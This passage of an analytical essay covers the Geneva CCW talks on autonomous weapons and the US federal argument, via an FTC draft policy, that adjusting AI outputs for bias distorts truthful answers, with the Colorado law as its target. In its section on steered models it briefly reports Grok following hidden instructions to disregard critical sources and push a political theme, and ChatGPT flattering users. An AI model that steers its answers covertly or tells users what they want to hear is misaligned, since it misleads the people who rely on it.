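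Even a high hit rate would not show that these drones obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because it includes hits on unlawful targets. Near the front, most civilians have left and most vehicles are military, so software that does well there could do much worse in a busy town.

### The missing measurements

No state has published error rates for automated targeting that outsiders can compare with human performance. The best-known figure, 90% accuracy for Lavender, came from unnamed Israeli officers describing an internal check, and the Israeli army disputes their account of the system.

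A useful test would show the software and trained analysts the same recordings of people whose identities are known from another source. The army could run it without firing any weapons, and would include recordings of bad weather and enemies in disguise. Using the threshold it uses in the field, it would report how many civilians the software and the analysts each flagged and how many fighters each missed.

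Combat records are harder to use because an army rarely finds out whether the people it decided not to attack were fighters. Research on bail has a similar problem. If the army does attack, its files may be the only evidence of who died, so a mistake in them can hide a mistaken killing. Independent investigators can sometimes check the files by interviewing families and neighbours, but they rarely know whether software recommended the strike.

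Measuring a system's faults doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. Long before 2003, exercises had exposed faults in the signal that identifies friendly aircraft, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

Some analysts who think AI could reduce civilian harm have studied such records. One is Larry Lewis of CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, who gave several briefings to the Patriot review. In 2013 he reported, using classified data on a year of air strikes in Afghanistan, that drone strikes had been about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties. American officials had praised drones for their precision, and drones can watch a target for hours. The crews' training and the way commanders used the drones are therefore more likely explanations than the aircraft itself.

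In later work for CNA, including *Redefining Human Control* (2018) and, with Andrew Ilachinski, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), Lewis examined past incidents for mistakes that software might have prevented. Software could warn a crew that civilians had entered the area since the last check, that the vehicle on the screen was no longer the one they had been following, or that a building carried a protective symbol such as a red cross.

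Proposals like these rest on better evidence than most claims of machine precision, because they start from errors that people made. The records can't show how often the software would catch those errors, or whether crews would become less careful once they had it. The warnings all give a person another reason to hold fire, and none requires a weapon that chooses its own targets, so someone could accept everything Lewis says about the warnings and still support a ban on autonomous weapons.

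### The talks in Geneva

The main forum for international rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and five protocols, each on a particular type of weapon. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement.

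Three positions met at the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, as Jurist, a legal news service, describes it:

- Russia said that the existing laws of war already govern these weapons. It cited its own 2024 paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.
- The United States favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.
- Most governments wanted binding rules, because states had not written the existing laws with automated targeting decisions in mind.

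The United States had claimed in its 2018 and 2020 working papers that machines are more precise. If that is true, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths, which supports the first two positions. But states could still agree on a treaty with binding rules that require a weapon to meet a measured standard before anyone uses it. The Russian position also depends on the premise that a commander who launches a weapon can foresee what it will attack well enough to apply the law at that moment.

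Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. Because it includes states that are only open to negotiating, the count is weaker evidence of support than a vote would be. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

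*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he reports the changes to the text in detail.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
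| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol" that would mainly spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborating an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators were considering a non-binding deal as the talks ran late on Friday 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, a group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide later whether to make it binding.

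Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The states now have a text to write, but any of them can still stop it from becoming binding.

### How much the arguments mattered

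Claims that machines would be precise or lawful probably explain little of this result. If they had persuaded most governments, a majority would not have supported binding rules. Russia's position doesn't seem to have depended on them either. Løvold reports that the head of its delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so arguments made in Geneva were unlikely to sway him.

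The claim that existing law is enough influenced the drafts. By Thursday, the text said that the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". The claim gave states that wanted no new limits a respectable legal reason, and let the majority make concessions without abandoning a treaty. But this wording didn't win Russia over, and the final text was even weaker.

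Military interest is a better explanation. Russia and the United States are both developing these weapons, and campaigners say both want to do so without restrictions. States rarely admit this motive, so the evidence is indirect, though Russia did cite defence interests in its paper. The war in Ukraine has strengthened the incentive, because a drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is more useful to an army whose enemy jams its signals.

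Under the consensus rule, the opposition of a few states decided the outcome for everyone. If all 98 states on the campaigners' list belong to the convention, they make up 77% of its members, enough for a two-thirds majority. Russia was one obstacle, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) names the United States among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

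A different voting rule would have produced a mandate, and perhaps a treaty, but it might not have restrained the states with the most advanced weapons. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs went outside the CCW because of its voting rule and wrote their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Many states joined, but Russia and the United States did not. Løvold thinks governments serious about limiting autonomous weapons will now have to work outside the convention too.

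## Whether an uncorrected output is the truthful one

At the Geneva talks, American diplomats argued that automated targeting could spare civilians. In domestic policy, federal officials have claimed more broadly since 2025 that a model's output is truthful until somebody alters it. On this view, a company that adjusts a model to avoid discrimination makes it less truthful, and one that does so quietly deceives its customers. The government has applied this idea to its own purchases of AI and used it against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms.

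### From disparate impact to "truthful outputs"

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, on the grounds that such rules push employers to consider race in order to balance their figures. It also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides similar state rules. The order was not specifically about AI. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so people such as Derek Mobley can still sue.

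In July 2025 Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order about the language models that agencies buy. The budget director, Russell Vought, told agencies in December how to apply it. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats the order's two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
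- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to put these principles into their purchasing rules, and they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. Every vendor must supply a use policy, a summary of the model's training and tests, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may also ask for the results of bias tests, or for any changes the vendor made to comply with non-federal government rules, which would include state discrimination laws.

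The memo sets no minimum score for models, so agencies depend heavily on what vendors report about themselves. It also doesn't call for an unaltered model. Developers have to train a model to admit uncertainty, and Vought's list of things to ask about includes the hidden instructions that shape a model's answers.

On the day Vought issued his memo, 11 December 2025, Trump signed another order saying that Colorado's law could "force AI models to produce false results". It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The wording assumes that the outputs are truthful before anyone alters them.

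Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, followed in January 2026 with a memo on military AI. He told his department not to use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with objectively truthful answers, and ordered officials to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary purchasing criterion. The same passage demanded models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military uses. The memo put both demands under the heading of realism about AI, though a company's limits on military use of its model have nothing to do with whether the model's answers are true.

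On 1 July 2026, almost four months late, the FTC released a draft for public comment, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August, a month after comments closed, and the FTC doesn't appear to have adopted it since. Even a final version would only announce how the agency reads the existing ban on deceptive practices. The FTC (2026) said that companies could be breaking that ban if they distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, asked businesses and consumers to report their experiences of "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

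### The argument and its premises

Put as plainly as possible, the argument runs like this:

1. A model's raw output is accurate, or at least as accurate as the technology allows.
2. Correcting it for differences between groups makes it less accurate.
3. Buyers expect accuracy.
4. A company that makes such corrections without saying so therefore deceives its buyers.

The FTC is more careful about accuracy in its own version. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency doesn't object to "hallucinations", false answers caused by a model's technical limits. It objects when a company deliberately makes a system pursue a goal that users didn't ask for and wouldn't expect. That objection can hold even if the raw output is poor. For example, a company that secretly trained a bad chatbot to recommend its advertisers' medicines would still be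 deceiving patients.

If a company changes a score because it is inaccurate for black applicants, the company is trying to correct the error and has no hidden goal to disclose. In objecting to Colorado's law, the FTC can treat such a change as a distortion only if the original score was right.

It is hard even to identify a language model's uncorrected output. Developers adjust every chatbot on the market towards the answers that raters prefer, so consumers have never seen an uncorrected one. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, says the proposal misunderstands how companies build AI and what "accurate" means. Jean-Philippe Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, says there is "no universal neutral baseline", because every output reflects the data and choices behind it.

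The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) told the FTC that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model as a whole. This is convincing for advice or a short story, but less so for factual questions such as the boiling point of water. Researchers can count how often a chatbot gets facts right and check whether a risk score is calibrated. The claim that raw output is accurate can therefore be tested in many cases, and one of the best tests comes from American hospitals.

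### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan studied a commercial score that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The score did not use race, and it predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. At the large teaching hospital they studied, the program automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3%.

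The score predicted costs about equally well for both races. But among patients at the cut-off, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, because American health care spends less on black patients, by about $1,800 a year for people with the same number of conditions. Some black patients can't easily get to a clinic, and some trust doctors less or get less care from them. The model correctly predicted that black patients would cost less, and the hospital took this to mean that they were healthier. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the program selected automatically. The researchers calculated that the share would have been 46.5% if the program had treated equally sick patients alike.

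The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data, again excluding race, and changed only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Number of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

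The model trained on illness found about 40% more of the chronic conditions but was worse at finding expensive patients. An insurer setting next year's budget should prefer the cost model, but hospitals had bought the score to find people who need help, so they should prefer the illness model. The manufacturer checked the original score against records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced that bias by 84%.

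A defender of the FTC could fairly reply that the researchers didn't adjust anyone's score for race. They fixed a badly chosen label, which made the model better at what its buyers wanted, and the proposal doesn't oppose that. But they found the mistake by comparing black and white patients, and a company that never makes such comparisons is unlikely to notice one like it. Laws against algorithmic discrimination give companies a reason to look. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to remove bias as a loss of accuracy, contrary to more than a decade of research. That overstates the proposal, though companies may well read the proposal that way and test less.

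The FTC has treated bias as a kind of inaccuracy. In December 2023 it took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system wrongly matched shoppers with suspected shoplifters. The agency found that the system particularly harmed black, Asian, Latino and women customers, and faulted the company for failing to test how accurate the matches were. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) cites the case as FTC precedent. Correcting such a system for the groups it misidentifies most would make it more accurate.

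### When a correction does cost accuracy

The argument is much stronger when the prediction is well calibrated, the label is the right one, and someone then changes the results to equalise error rates. In another version of the earlier invented example, the tool again flagged half of group A and a fifth of group B, now with 400 people in each group. Its flags were right 70% of the time in both groups, but the false positive rate was 30% in group A and 7.5% in group B.

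To bring group A's rate down to 7.5%, the county could remove the flags from 150 of the 200 flagged people at random. Each flagged person has a 70% chance of rearrest, so the county would avoid 45 mistaken flags but miss another 105 people whom police later rearrest. The share of group A that the tool classifies correctly would drop from 70% to 55%.

Someone who thinks a needless jailing is three times as bad as a missed rearrest might still welcome the change, because 45 × 3 is more than 105. But by the same reasoning, the county should also release the flagged people in group B, whose risk is just as high. The sensible remedy would be to raise the cut-off for everyone, which needs no adjustment by group.

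In 2017, Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and three colleagues used the Broward County records to estimate the harm from equalising false positive rates, assuming the county would detain 30% of defendants. Compared with a single cut-off for everyone, equalising the rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7%, and about 14% of the people detained would be low-risk. They measured violent crime by rearrest, so biased policing could make the harm look larger or smaller than it is. Still, the bias in the records is very unlikely to cancel it exactly.

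A buyer would want to know if a vendor had adjusted a score this way. If the vendor didn't disclose it and advertised the score as the best available forecast, the FTC's description would fit. The officials' argument leaves out that the health score and the adjusted bail score are different cases, and that a company can learn which kind it has only by testing.

### Models that companies have steered

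Some companies have steered models away from facts. In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 got some who were black or Asian. Google stopped the feature from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said the company had tuned it to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The July 2025 order gives the similar example of a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

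Google was trying to fix a real fault. In 2023 Bloomberg used Stable Diffusion, another image generator, to make thousands of pictures of people in various jobs. About 3% of the judges in them were women, compared with 34% of American judges, so the uncorrected output badly misrepresented the legal profession. But Google's clumsy correction produced historically false pictures. An accurate system would show judges roughly as they are and German soldiers of 1943 as they were, which takes more tuning than Google had done.

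Other steering has gone in a different political direction. In February 2025 users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had acted without approval. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It partly blamed training that gave too much weight to users' approval.

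These cases support the FTC's general concern that a company can shape answers in ways its users can't see, but not its case against the states, because none of these companies was trying to comply with a discrimination law. The proposal itself offers little evidence. All but one of its examples are hypothetical, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, BCLP. One hypothetical involves a company that trains a model to correct what its developers believe are "historical injustices" in the facts.

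### What buyers expect

The FTC relies mainly on advertising to show that consumers expect accuracy. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The proposal also cites a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers further. If that is right, hidden steering could mislead many people.

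EPIC argues that a reasonable consumer also assumes companies obey the law, including state law, and won't discriminate against her when she applies for a job or a flat. It cites a poll, published by a civil rights coalition, in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. Few people would see a conflict between these expectations, since most have never had to choose between calibration and equal error rates. The advertising is ambiguous in the same way, since a company that promises a "safe" and "accurate" product tells buyers that it pursues more than one goal.

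An employer who buys a hiring tool wants good workers and no lawsuits, and would probably be glad to hear that the vendor had tested it for bias. The applicant didn't buy the tool and may not know it exists. A disclosure to the employer would satisfy much of the FTC's concern without informing the applicant.

The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving users by clearly disclosing what its system prioritises, but a line buried in the terms of service isn't enough. Stanford Law School's *When (or How) Principles Can Become Law* (2026) points out that the proposal would shift the burden of proof. Today a company can argue that users have no particular expectation about a system's internal goals. Under the proposal, the FTC would presume that users expect truth, and the company would have to show that it had told them otherwise.

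Kevin Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, argues in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that disclosure also weakens the case for overriding state laws. Courts find that federal law displaces state law by implication when nobody can obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted. A company could obey both Colorado and the FTC by telling users what it had done. That leaves obstruction, which Ferguson called "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. Moriarty thinks the proposal all but abandons that theory, since it states only that state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with federal law and doesn't identify any particular law that does.

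Moriarty also stresses that the ban on deception covers what companies claim about their chatbots, not what the chatbots answer. A company could build a chatbot with any politics it liked, as long as it didn't imply otherwise. He finds the theory of implied promises surprisingly broad, and notes that a later commission could use it against chatbots that favour advertisers or misuse personal data. On state laws, Arnold & Porter suggests the FTC will probably argue that companies under pressure from Colorado will alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, making hidden distortion more likely. This prediction may be right, but nobody has yet produced a case.

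Some people who share the administration's dislike of state AI laws also oppose the proposal. In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), the free-market think tank R Street agrees that fifty sets of state rules would hurt American companies, but says Congress should deal with them. It objects to "algorithmic speech policing" by federal officials who would judge which outputs are ideological. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law opposes the proposal for a different reason. Its *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other groups signed, cites evidence of bias in health care and employment and asks the FTC to withdraw the proposal.

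### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the law defined to include unlawful differences in treatment or impact. Businesses had to assess their systems regularly, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible.

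The law's text did not require developers to falsify results. A company could have met the duty by testing a model and choosing a better label, as the makers of the health score did. A nervous company might instead have taken an easier route, such as quietly moving the cut-off for one group. The law exempted many chatbots that only answer questions, provided their use policies banned discriminatory or harmful content. That condition was the closest the law came to regulating what a chatbot says.

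In his signing statement, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, worried about the bill's effect on a young industry and objected that it regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Trump made much the same complaint about disparate impact in his order a year later. In August 2025, after lawmakers failed to agree on changes, they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

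xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law compelled developers to discriminate, in breach of the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a federal court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the law until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled on the challenge. The court therefore hadn't decided whether xAI was right.

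The state House passed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, by 57 votes to 6 on 9 May. It replaces the general duty to guard against algorithmic discrimination with rules on disclosure and consumer rights, and uses existing civil rights laws as the standard for bias. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Vendors can still sometimes be liable when customers use their products to discriminate. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC proposes new policy on AI accuracy*, the FTC objects to this liability and says the new law raises many of the same concerns as the old one.

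The timing suggests that the lawsuit hastened the change, but the reasons for it go back further. Polis had asked for a narrower law since 2024, and businesses had lobbied for one. Levy (2026) reports in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that lawmakers elsewhere had also stepped back from broad bills, including attempts to hold developers accountable for bias, after governors resisted them as too burdensome for the industry. The public record doesn't show how much weight Colorado's legislators gave each of these pressures, and there is little sign that the claim about false results persuaded them.

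The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups have asked the attorney general to reconsider his proposed rules, which they say may conflict with existing laws and leave too little time to prepare. PPC Land says that the April court order also covers legislation amending the old law, so enforcement could start after the replacement law takes effect. The original law never came into force, so nobody will find out whether it would have made any model less accurate.
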